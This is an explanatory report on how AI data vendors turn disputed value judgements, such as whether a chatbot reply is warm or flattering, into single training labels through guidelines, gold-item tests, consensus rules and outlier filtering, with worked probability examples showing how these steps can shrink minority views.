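# Quality Control at AI Data Vendors and Who Settles Disputed Value Judgements

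## How a disputed judgement becomes a single training label

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to examples used to train or test a machine-learning system. For a chatbot, the examples are mostly replies, and the judgements range from checkable ones, such as whether code works, to debatable ones, such as whether a reply is kind or only flattering. AI developers, the clients, buy much of this work from vendors, which recruit people, run the labelling and deliver the data. Raters make the first judgement on each item, following written instructions called a guideline. The vendor's quality-control staff score the raters, settle their differences and decide which judgements count as correct.

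Standard training methods expect one label per item, so a disputed item still needs a single answer. Choosing that answer is ordinary quality assurance when it can be checked, but when the question is debatable, it is not obvious whose answer will become the label.

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published a rare account of such work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI hires to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. Part of their task is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them, and to stop it from presenting itself as human. 404 Media calls these contractors reviewers, but in this report they are raters because they give the first judgement. A "reviewer" here is a person who checks a rater's work.

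A Lily rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked before. The rater summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of replies. One of the leaked instruction guides describes the style of an excellent reply as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so the rating depends largely on how the rater interprets "appropriately". Other clauses are much firmer. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but may not write "as a chef, I like to..." or claim to know what the user's trouble is like.

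404 Media quotes none of the real prompts, to protect its sources, so this example is invented. A user pastes in their first short story, mentions that two magazines have rejected it, and asks what the chatbot thinks. Reply A calls the story moving and the user brave for trying again, then says the ending is rushed. Reply B also says the ending is rushed, in more detail, but doesn't mention the rejections. One rater prefers A because it treats the user decently, while another marks it down for flattery.

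### From guideline to delivered label

The client writes the guideline, or at least approves it. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality control that follows into setting up the pipeline, producing the data and accepting it. Most of its authors work at the vendor Toloka. The tutorial describes recommended practice rather than a particular project, so the route below combines its stages with Lily's question.

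During set-up, the vendor selects raters, trains them and gives them an entry exam. It also prepares control tasks, or gold items, which have pre-set answers and are used to measure each rater's performance. During production, several raters judge each item independently. The number of raters per item is called the overlap, and Artemova and colleagues recommend a dynamic overlap, which can vary between items. The vendor also uses software to track working time and limit copying and pasting, and applies anti-fraud rules to detect cheating.

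Suppose five raters split three to two in favour of A on the short-story item. Whether that is enough depends on the consensus threshold, the level of agreement an item needs before the vendor accepts its label. A simple majority vote would accept A. Under a stricter threshold, the item goes to adjudication, where another person or a meeting decides. A reviewer may also approve the rating, return it or change it. At acceptance, the work goes through automatic metrics, which are machine checks, and auditors from the vendor or the client inspect a sample of finished work and can overrule it. The vendor then delivers one line of data: A is better than B. Unless the client has also ordered the individual ratings, the three-to-two split and the reasons on both sides stay with the vendor.

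OpenAI's contractor work includes reviewers who check other contractors' work and have their own instructions. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained a document written for these reviewers and spoke to three people on various OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for the vendor Mercor. Some of OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The passages Cox quotes are about catching raters who use AI to do their job, which is a question of fact. They do not show how reviewers handle a dispute over warmth, and Cox does not link them to Lily.

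### What the label is for

The commonest use of a label like "A is better than B" is to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual mathematics. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

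P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, while keeping it close to an earlier version.

If the vendor sends the client all five judgements on the short story, the best fit for that item is a probability of 0.6, which means a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the vendor sends only the merged label, a wider gap always fits better. Other items and the usual constraints on training limit the gap in practice, but the merged label still pushes the model towards treating a near-tie as a clear win for the reply with the compliments in it.

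Clients also use human judgements in other forms. A grading rubric is a checklist that a person or program uses to score replies. A model answer is a reply that someone writes or corrects for the chatbot to imitate. Its wording reflects the writer's own view of the contested choice, so a writer who thinks the user deserves a kind word includes one. An evaluation set is used to test a finished model.

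*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation set on this question, with 500 scenarios and ten written rules. Under one rule, praise should match the grounds for it; under another, a reply should acknowledge relevant feelings and efforts that the user has shared. Reply A plausibly breaks the first rule if the story is not moving, and reply B breaks the second. Pulipaka and colleagues score flattery and empathy separately because they object to ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which acknowledging a user's feelings can itself count towards sycophancy. They argue that penalising such acknowledgement will make models cold and dismissive. Two groups of researchers who have studied the matter closely would therefore grade the same sentence acknowledging a user's feelings differently, and a contractor with a queue of tasks is unlikely to find the judgement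 easier.

### Errors and disagreements

A rater who overlooks that the user asked for an opinion, or clicks the wrong button, has made an error. A rater who passes "as a chef, I like to..." has also made an error, even if they disagree with the rule against it. A disagreement is a difference that remains after raters have read the item carefully and understood the guideline. If they differ because of their values, the item is a contested item. Other disagreements arise because raters interpret the request differently, as when one rater thought the short-story writer wanted comfort and the other thought the writer wanted criticism. Lily's requirement that raters first summarise the request could reveal this kind of disagreement.

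Errors are common enough to justify a lot of checking. One contractor told Cox that they had used AI for "a little boost" and lost the job over it. Another, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. No client should want those labels, but sabotage and sincere disagreement look the same in the data. Both appear as judgements that differ from everyone else's, and much of quality control works by finding such differences.

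Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on the purpose of the task. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of labelling. In a prescriptive task, raters apply the one belief set out in the guideline, so if a rater deviates, either the rater has made an error or the guideline needs repair. In a descriptive task, the client wants to know what different people think, so a vendor that "corrects" minority labels destroys some of the data the client was paying for.

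To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

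| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa implies that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, so the observed 73.9% is only about seven points better than chance. The prescriptive group's result is encouraging for quality control because it suggests that people can set aside their own view and apply a written one, though it does not show that the written view is right. The control group's result is more troubling because its members believed they were applying a standard, yet they agreed no more than people giving their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they split over. A vendor that ran the control group's task as prescriptive would be collecting personal opinions and marking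 the unpopular ones as mistakes. The academic study used tweets and two possible labels, so its exact figures will not transfer to chatbot replies, but the mechanism probably will.

A small study of sycophancy suggests that raters partly share a standard for judging it. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three raters independently applied a written rubric to 48 chatbot interactions, and pairs of raters reached the same verdict 86.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the three raters also wrote the paper, which probably raised the agreement. On one of the rubric's three conditions, "User Cue", they agreed 80.6% of the time, but alpha was only 0.46. A vendor could report either figure as its quality score. These figures don't distinguish carelessness from a difference in values. To do that, someone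 has to ask the raters why they chose as they did and check whether they still disagree after rereading the guideline.

Clients often run value questions as prescriptive tasks, mostly because they are building a product that has to behave in a particular way. Röttger and colleagues give the example of social media companies, which need moderation models that apply company policy whatever the moderators believe. Similarly, OpenAI is entitled to decide that ChatGPT must not pose as a chef. Cost is another reason. Sap and colleagues gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples, and no client will pay for that many raters on thousands of items. A prescriptive task also lets the vendor report agreement between raters as evidence of quality at delivery. In a descriptive task, agreement measures how subjective the question is but is weak evidence of whether the raters did good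 work.

The prescriptive approach also has a principled argument in its favour, which is that it puts the chosen belief in writing, where people can inspect it and object. This is an advantage over unexplained clicks, but it depends on outsiders being able to read the guideline and on the guideline containing the answer. Lily's guides became public only through a leak, as Facebook's 300-page moderation guidelines had in 2021, and the phrase "appropriately warm" does not provide an answer for the short story.

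### When a ruling sets a norm

Buyl and colleagues borrow the term "discretion" from legal theory for the latitude raters have in deciding which reply is better. Raters have discretion when principles conflict or give too little guidance. In their example, a tired, unfocused user asks a chatbot what is wrong. Being accurate, referring the user to a doctor and calming them are all sensible aims, but each favours a different reply. Buyl and colleagues examined two public safety preference datasets and concluded that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Lily seems to have similar conflicts, as Tech Times UK relays a rater's complaint that its rules keep shifting and often clash.

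A person sets a norm when the guideline leaves a question open and their ruling on it then governs other items or other raters. Both conditions must hold. A reviewer who sends back a reply containing "as a chef" is enforcing an existing rule, even if many raters take note. A reviewer who quietly switches the short story from A to B is using discretion to fill a gap, but only for that item. If a team lead announces that praising a user's courage always counts as flattery, and raters start marking such praise down, the lead has set a norm by adding a rule that wasn't in the guideline.

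The definition concerns reach within the labelling work because a ruling that shifts several hundred labels in the same direction is far harder for other labels to offset than a single label among thousands. Every label also has reach beyond that work, since the reward model generalises from it and the chatbot then talks to millions of people. Buyl and colleagues stress this multiplication as a difference from courts, where precedent builds slowly enough for others to correct it.

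The condition that the guideline left the question open is harder to apply, because staff who make a ruling will tend to feel that they are only reading the text. The control group in the hate-speech experiment suggests checking this by giving the guideline, without coaching, to fresh and careful raters. If they still disagree after a second reading, the text has not settled the question, and whoever settles it is adding something that the text does not contain.

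Several parties could have settled the judgement about the short story. Whoever wrote the guideline could have included a line on praise for effort. The raters' own tastes could have settled it, since a vendor that recruits people who like bluntness will deliver preferences for bluntness even if nobody rules on the question. Quality-control staff could have settled it through an answer key, a reviewer's correction or a reply to a rater's question, and the client could have done so by rejecting a batch as too gushing. The label could also have come from a software default. If the rating form has no button for a tie, a rater who finds A and B equally good has to click one of them, and may well click the one on the left, though nobody at the vendor or the client decided that the left-hand reply should win.

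## Gold items: answer keys that decide who keeps rating

An answer key settles a question indirectly, through raters' scores on gold items. Suppose the short story becomes a gold item with B as the correct answer. Raters who prefer A lose marks, and if there are enough similar items, they lose the work. Nobody then has to overrule them on the real items, because they no longer rate them.

Most gold items are much duller than this, and vendors have good reasons to use them. A rater who picks between two replies at random, as one of Cox's contractors had done, has only about a 0.1% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 gold items right. Gold items also expose raters who have misread the guideline or never opened it. They are probably less effective at catching raters who use AI, since a chatbot's answers may well match the key.

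### Entry tests and hidden checks

A vendor can set gold items as an entry test, or hide them among ordinary tasks to keep checking raters who have already passed. Appen, a data vendor whose platform also lets clients run their own labelling jobs, offers both. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, the person running the job picks items from the project's data, enters the correct answers with a reason for each, and chooses a minimum accuracy. Raters must reach that accuracy in a quiz before starting and maintain it while they work.

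The share of hidden gold items varies widely. Appen's *Quality Management* describes pages of five to ten items with one gold item on each, or 10–20% of the work. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* (2023) recommends making at least 1% of tasks gold items, but Toloka elsewhere calls 30% a good share, while warning that extra gold items can make labelling more expensive. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), a research project on rating arguments, at least a fifth of each rater's judgements were on gold items.

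Pass marks are mostly between 70% and 90%, and entry tests can turn away many applicants. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which had people compare summaries of long documents, tested 787 candidates on 20 samples that experts had labelled, and 167 passed. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark on the risks of AI tutors, gave 33 crowd raters a ten-item test, and 24 passed. These pass rates do not separate people who failed through carelessness from people who had a defensible view that differed from the key.

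Some projects retrain raters who fail, while others block them for a time or remove them. Under the settings in Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, Appen removes a rater who falls below the minimum accuracy and replaces all their answers with other people's. This improves the data if the rater was careless, but it also discards careful judgements on real items if the rater failed because they disagreed with the key.

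Raters can also learn from gold items. When a rater misses one, Appen normally shows them the correct answer and the reason for it, and it advises that both should follow the written instructions. If they do, the rater learns the guideline. But if the guideline doesn't settle the question, whoever wrote the key sets a norm, because every rater who reads the explanation learns which answer will keep them in work. A B-rater might then start labelling like an A-rater and stay in the pool.

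### Who writes the key

On Appen's platform, the person running the job supplies the key, and may work for the client or the vendor. In research projects, the client's own researchers often supply it. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like chatbot replies are in 47 languages, tested raters on categories including tone, which is close to Lily's question about warmth. The researchers labelled the test items themselves, set a pass mark of 80% and retrained anyone who scored below it. Raters from an outside vendor first had to pass the vendor's own quizzes. The researchers' tests used English examples, so their sense of good tone in English helped decide who was ready to judge tone in other languages.

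Clients can also have experienced raters write the answer key. In Toloka's *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks*, software picks the items and experienced raters label them. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes an even less curated version at Qure.ai, a health-technology company. Khan's team had hired three raters to transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them and extract facts from them. A call becomes gold as soon as trusted people (doctors, administrators or the most senior rater) have done all three tasks on it. Each batch of 30 calls contains three gold ones, which new raters cannot distinguish from the rest.

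The supply of gold calls grows as trusted people work, and Khan's team did not hold meetings to choose them. When a gold call enters a batch, the software saves a fixed copy of the trusted answer so that later edits cannot change an old score. The pass marks, which Khan calls "educated guesses", are 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and extraction.

Khan prefers gold items to agreement between raters because three people who mishear the same word will agree and still be wrong. That is a good argument for "measles" and "malaria", where somebody can replay the recording. It doesn't apply to the short story, where no recording can show whether praising the user's courage was kind or flattering. A gold score on that item therefore measures agreement with a few trusted people instead of with other raters. Turning whatever those people have labelled into gold items also means that nobody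 has to decide whether an item is a suitable test.

Scale AI, another vendor, took more care over this on an early OpenAI project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four continuations or summaries, and accepted that there was often no clear right answer. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters and made gold items only where several of them agreed. It then mixed the gold items into freelancers' work and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. How often a freelancer saw a gold item depended partly on how confident Scale was in them.

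Afterwards, Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices with the raters'. When choosing the most positive continuation, two researchers agreed 62% of the time, two raters 38%, and a researcher and a rater 44%, where chance would give 25%. Even the researchers differed on more than a third of the items. Ziegler and colleagues also noted that Scale did not show its customers the details of how it found good workers and discarded the others' data. Such a client receives labels from the workers who passed and does not learn what the others would have said.

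### How a contested key changes the pool

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of applicants hold view A on a class of contested items, such as praise for effort, and 40% hold view B. The entry test has 20 gold items and a pass mark of 17. Sixteen are clear, and every applicant gets each one right with probability 0.95. The other four are contested, and the key gives A as the answer to all of them. The guideline doesn't settle the question, so applicants go by their own view. A-raters match the key on each one with probability 0.9, and B-raters with probability 0.2.

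Let X be the number of clear items an applicant gets right and Y the number of contested items on which they match the key. If the answers are independent, then:

P(pass) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(X ≥ 17 − y), summed over y = 0 to 4

Here X follows a binomial distribution with 16 trials and probability 0.95. Y follows one with four trials and probability 0.9 for A-raters or 0.2 for B-raters. An applicant who matches the key on all four contested items needs only 13 of the 16 clear ones, which happens 99.3% of the time. One who matches on a single contested item needs all 16, which happens 44% of the time, and one who matches on none cannot pass. Adding up the cases, 97.2% of A-raters pass and 33.1% of B-raters do. View A's share of the pool is then:

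(0.6 × 0.972) / (0.6 × 0.972 + 0.4 × 0.331) ≈ 0.815

Both groups were equally careful on the clear items, yet the pool has gone from 60% A-raters to about 82% before anyone has labelled a real item, and majority voting would widen A's lead further. The test is also worse at screening out careless raters than it looks. B-raters average 16 correct answers, one short of the pass mark. A sloppy rater who has a one-in-five chance of getting each item wrong has the same average, but their score varies more, so they pass 41% of the time, more often than a careful B-rater.

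The damage depends heavily on how many contested items the test contains. With 20 items and a pass mark of 17 throughout, the results are:

| Contested items keyed to A | A-raters who pass | B-raters who pass | View A's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 98% | 94% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 63.7% |
| 3 | 98% | 62% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 97% | 33% | 81.5% |

One contested item does little harm, because the pass mark allows three misses. The harm becomes serious when a rater's disagreements with the answer key use up the misses allowed for ordinary slips. A test with no contested items avoids this problem, and someone clicking at random still has only a 0.1% chance of passing.

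Scale's rule of using only items on which trusted raters agree would reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose three trusted raters are drawn at random from the same 60/40 population and must be unanimous. About 29% of contested items would still become gold, and four-fifths of those would have A as the answer. If all three raters held view A, 73% would become gold, nearly all with A as the answer. Agreement among trusted raters shows that an item is clear only if those raters hold different views on the kind of question being tested.

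The best defence of a contested key is that the client may want view A and is entitled to ask for it, which is a reason to put the rule in the guideline. The hate-speech experiment suggests that many B-raters would apply a written rule they disliked. If they applied it as reliably as A-raters, they would pass at the same rate. When the rule is unwritten, the key selects raters who already share the key-writer's view or are good at guessing it.

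### How OpenAI and Meta chose their raters

There is no public figure for how many gold items in commercial projects are contested, but two large developers have published the tests they used to choose raters. Ouyang and colleagues describe OpenAI's test in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Its researchers first labelled a set of prompts and replies for sensitive content, including anything political or judgemental that could arouse strong negative feelings, and then measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. They also compared candidates' rankings of replies with their own.

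Candidates then wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used their judgement to make the final choice, with soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement with them and six out of seven for writing. OpenAI wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different groups, and there is no sign that it meant to narrow the range of opinion, but it measured that alertness by agreement with its own staff. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, likewise defined a rater's accuracy as agreement with the researchers' preferences, which came to about 73%.

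Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this meant aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to the raters' preferences. Selection mattered even more because most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so each label depended entirely on who had passed the screening.

One result from the project is evidence against a strong filtering effect. OpenAI also hired raters from the same sources without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. If screening had produced a like-minded team, the screened raters should have agreed more. However, screening could have made raters much more alike in their value judgements with little effect on overall agreement, since only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content and about 1% asked for a moral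 judgement.

Meta's tests for *Llama 2* (2023) went further into questions of value. One had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. Another asked them to grade and rank replies on 31 questions. Meta built the key for this test from its own team members' answers, and applicants had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 questions, or at least 87%. Because this key consists of colleagues' preferences, it is much harder to separate skill from taste than in the sensitive-topics test, which had guidelines behind it.

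*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published about their alignment work, found no further information from OpenAI on how it selected raters for GPT-4 and later models. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a different kind of filter. The developers gave all prompts on controversial topics to raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had received extra training in ethical annotation. This was partly to protect other raters from distressing material, but it also meant that one institution's people handled the questions most likely to divide Poles.

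### Telling a careless rater from a dissenting one

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) distinguishes between spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who read an item differently from the majority. It recommends removing the first two groups and keeping the third. Filters that compare raters with one another raise the same concern. *ARTICLE* (2024) warns that treating distance from the average opinion as a sign of poor work can silence minority views, and proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. This check helps catch random clicking, but someone who has misread the guideline can also be consistent.

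Careless raters and raters who disagree with the others can both be dropped from a project. For the hate-speech study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled German TikTok comments about immigration. Some items were attention checks that told the rater which answers to select, so a rater's politics could not affect the result. The researchers excluded one rater who got only two of three checks right. Another passed the checks but agreed very little with the others on whether comments were positive or negative (average kappa 0.13), and was not among the six who stayed. The checks had already shown that this rater was reading the comments. The rater may well have misunderstood the scale, but the kappa could not show why they differed.

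Attention checks can screen raters without an answer key for the value questions themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences about chatbot replies through a vendor, used them for 9.4% of tasks in its training phase. Raters worked in groups of 500 from one country and language, and a group could not start the main work until it had passed at least 85% of its checks. In the main phase, the researchers also asked for a written reason for 28% of preferences. They removed more than 350 people for repeated failures, even though the answer key left out the contested questions.

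Another remedy is to read the rater's explanation before deciding. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), on testing Russian-language models, required a 0.7 match with reference answers, and when a candidate's answer differed, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the discrepancy was. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how different people judge the safety of AI-generated images, used software to flag suspicious raters, including anyone who had chosen "Not harmful" more than 35 times. That rule alone could have removed people who were simply hard to offend, so reviewers examined each case by hand, and a thoughtful comment could save a rater's data. This takes staff time and leaves the reviewer to decide which disagreements are reasonable.

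*D2VBench* (2026), which tests language models on everyday value dilemmas, takes the opposite approach. It required raters to have a master's degree and "no obvious value biases". They also had to label 50 samples and reach a kappa of about 0.75 with experts' answers, which means matching about 44 of the 50 if each dilemma had two equally common answers. On such a test, sharing the experts' values looks like having no bias, and an applicant can fail for weighing family duty or personal freedom differently.

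### Contesting the key

Raters can sometimes object to a gold item. On Appen's platform, they can contest an item they missed and give a reason. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Question Review Page*, the job owner sees the percentages of raters who missed and contested each item. The owner can change the answer, disable the item or mark it as reviewed and valid. After a change, the platform recalculates scores, and raters who failed because of that item can return to work. If too many raters miss and contest a job's gold items, Appen pauses the job automatically.

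This works well for plain errors. Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* includes a negative tweet with "Neutral" as its pre-set answer. Every rater had marked it "Negative", and Appen tells the job owner to correct the key. Contested items are harder to spot. In the worked example, 38% of the original applicants would miss each one, so it could easily be mistaken for a hard but fair question. Among those who passed the test, only about 23% would miss a similar item. The test thus removes many of the people whose objections would have shown that the key was arguable.

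The job owner also judges complaints about a key that they may have written themselves. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* offers a better approach, accepting more than one answer when an item is subjective. If the test in the example accepted both A and B on its four contested items, 99% of each group would pass. Everyone would get those four items right, which would raise a random clicker's chance of passing, but only to about 1%. A client that wanted to enforce view A could instead make the instructions clearer, as Appen advises when raters keep missing a correct item.

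Appen lets job owners hide the answers to gold items so that raters can't share them. Raters then aren't told which items were gold, so they can't learn from their mistakes on those items or contest the key.

### What raters know about their scores

Many raters say they do not know how employers judge their work. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, September 2025), the union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said the measures they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The question also covered speed and other measures besides gold items.

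In the interviews, a worker at the vendor Telus described weekly scoring on quality-control tasks, with no training for the more complicated work. Another, at GlobalLogic, had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of AI replies they had to rate. Even the careful raters in the worked example, who get 95% of clear items right, would on average miss that target.

A former worker on Outlier, a labelling platform, said of its projects that they "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". A non-expert had marked down an answer by this worker, who was an expert in business. Managers who did not want to do the work of a proper appeal told people to raise their average by submitting more good work. That is reasonable advice for someone who has made a slip, but it is of little use to someone who disagrees with the standard, because they will lose marks whenever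 the same question comes up.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said platforms justify withholding the reasons as a precaution against scammers. In the sample settings in Toloka's documentation (2023), a rater who gets fewer than 75% of recent gold items right loses access to the project for ten days. The recorded reason is "Control tasks were not completed", although the rater did complete them and gave answers that differed from the key. Only the client can see that comment.

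## Consensus rules: merging several judgements into one

Raters who pass the gold items then judge real ones, and a consensus rule merges their answers for each item into one label. The rule applies to every item in the job and contains nothing about flattery or warmth.

Counts of how often people use each rule come mostly from research data. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages. The creators used a simple majority for 48 datasets, extra raters from outside the original pool for 27, and meetings for eight. For nine datasets, they discarded the disputed items. A few creators favoured one answer, either by breaking ties in favour of "hateful" or by applying that label once a set number of raters had chosen it. People's values differ on hate speech, so the survey is closer to this report's subject than most. But it covers mainly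 public datasets, and companies may work differently.

### Majority vote

Majority voting is good at removing slips. If each of three raters gets a clear item right 95% of the time, and their slips are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. With five raters, it is right 99.9% of the time.

The same arithmetic works against a minority view. In the worked example, the entry test left a pool in which about 82% of raters hold view A. On a contested item, an A-rater chooses A with probability 0.9 and a B-rater with probability 0.2, so the probability that a single rater from this pool chooses A is:

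p = 0.815 × 0.9 + 0.185 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77

The probability that at least two of three raters choose A is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.87. Without the entry test, the probability of choosing A would have been 0.62 for a single vote and 0.68 for a majority of three. The table shows the results several rules would give for 1,000 such items if the vendor draws the raters for each item independently.

| Rule | Labelled A | Labelled B | Discarded | A's share of labels | A's share without the entry test |
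|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 770 | 230 | 0 | 77% | 62% |
| Majority of three | 866 | 134 | 0 | 87% | 68% |
| Majority of five | 917 | 83 | 0 | 92% | 72% |
| Unanimity of three, rest discarded | 457 | 12 | 531 | 97% | 81% |
| B if any of three raters chooses it | 457 | 543 | 0 | 46% | 24% |

Adding raters, the usual remedy for noisy data, reduces the minority's share further. The rule in the last row works like the hate-speech thresholds, where a few votes for "hateful" are enough. From the same votes, B gets 13% of the labels under a majority rule and 54% under this one. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has more influence over the result than any rater.

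Majority labels also exaggerate the preference a reward model learns, as the merged three-to-two vote did. If the model cannot tell one contested item from another, it would learn a score gap of about 1.87 from majority labels in the filtered pool, compared with ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, from individual votes in the unfiltered pool.

A majority vote on a single item has a good claim to be fair because it disappoints the fewest raters. That claim is weaker over a thousand similar items if the same people lose nearly every time. In the example, 40% of applicants hold view B, but B gets 13% of the labels. A developer could reply that it needs a consistent policy, since a chatbot that comforts some rejected writers and not others, for no visible reason, would be worse than one that responds consistently. That is a good reason to have a policy, but it doesn't explain why the raters who happened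 to pass an entry test should choose it.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings make the related objection that majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and is worth having, and that agreement among raters reveals it. The first assumption is already in doubt on a contested item. Voting also leaves the reasons for the split unexamined, so nobody learns whether two raters misread the request or valued kindness more.

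### Unanimity, with the rest discarded

Discarding every disputed item gives view B a smaller share of the labels than majority voting does, although it looks more cautious because nobody is outvoted. In the worked example, it removes more than half of the contested items. The 469 that remain are those on which three people from a mostly A pool happened to agree, and only 12 of them are labelled B. Discarding items also gives the reward model fewer labels to learn from.

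*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences, such as jokes and emojis, leaves them out where they would be inappropriate, for instance in a letter to a tax official. Three raters judged whether each preference suited each situation, and Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases where all three agreed. This unanimity rule removed just 5.7% of the candidate preferences.

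Yoon and colleagues had already cut the situations from 49 to 39, leaving out those where people's judgements might vary with their relationships or culture, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. Such a cut makes a high rate of unanimity easier to reach. The three raters were also authors on the paper, though they worked independently and came from different age groups and cultural backgrounds.

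This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, because a test with arguable answers would penalise good models for taking the other side. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may not cover informal or socially delicate messages. The drawback is that a model's score doesn't show how it would write to the ex-partner, where tact matters at least as much as with a tax official.

A project can lose more items to disagreement even when its raters have a written criterion. For *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, three doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of outputs, including text, images and audio. Each comparison had its own criterion, such as whether a reply strongly discourages unethical behaviour. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, then another 15% because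 the raters reached no consensus. They do not separate mistakes from differences in taste, so the 15% does not measure how many items were contested.

If a vendor discards the short story from its training data, the reward model will still score replies to similar stories, using what it learned from other items. Discarding the story from an evaluation set leaves the chatbot's response to such stories untested.

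### Dropping the outlying scores

A vendor can also keep the item and discard the raters who disagree about it. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 raters in the United States, working through Scale AI, scored replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities.

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three raters first scored each item. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it, and only the three ratings closest to one another stayed in the data. Scale AI also removed the work of raters whom it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with the others. NVIDIA then dropped items whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. In total, Scale AI and NVIDIA excluded about half of all the ratings.

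In slides about the project, Wang, Dong and colleagues give an example with five scores: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean is 0.8, but the three closest scores are all 0. If the 4 was a mistake, 0 is clearly the better label.

In the short story example, the same rule can discard one side of a close split. Suppose the first three raters give reply A scores of 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness. The gap is three points, so two more raters join and give it 4 and 1. The mean is now 2.8, but the three closest scores are all 4, so the rule discards the scores of the two raters who found the reply flattering. If the later rater who gave a 4 had given a 1, the mean would have been 2.2, but the three closest scores would all have been 1, and the label would have moved from the top of the scale to near the bottom.

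HelpSteer2's rule keeps milder disagreements, so scores of 3, 3 and 1 would all have stayed. Wang, Dong and colleagues set the two-point limit partly because they recognised that raters can differ through personal preference as well as misunderstanding. Most of the disputes were probably not about values. Helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94 in the finished data, so a rater who gave a very different score may often have missed a factual error or spotted one that the others had missed.

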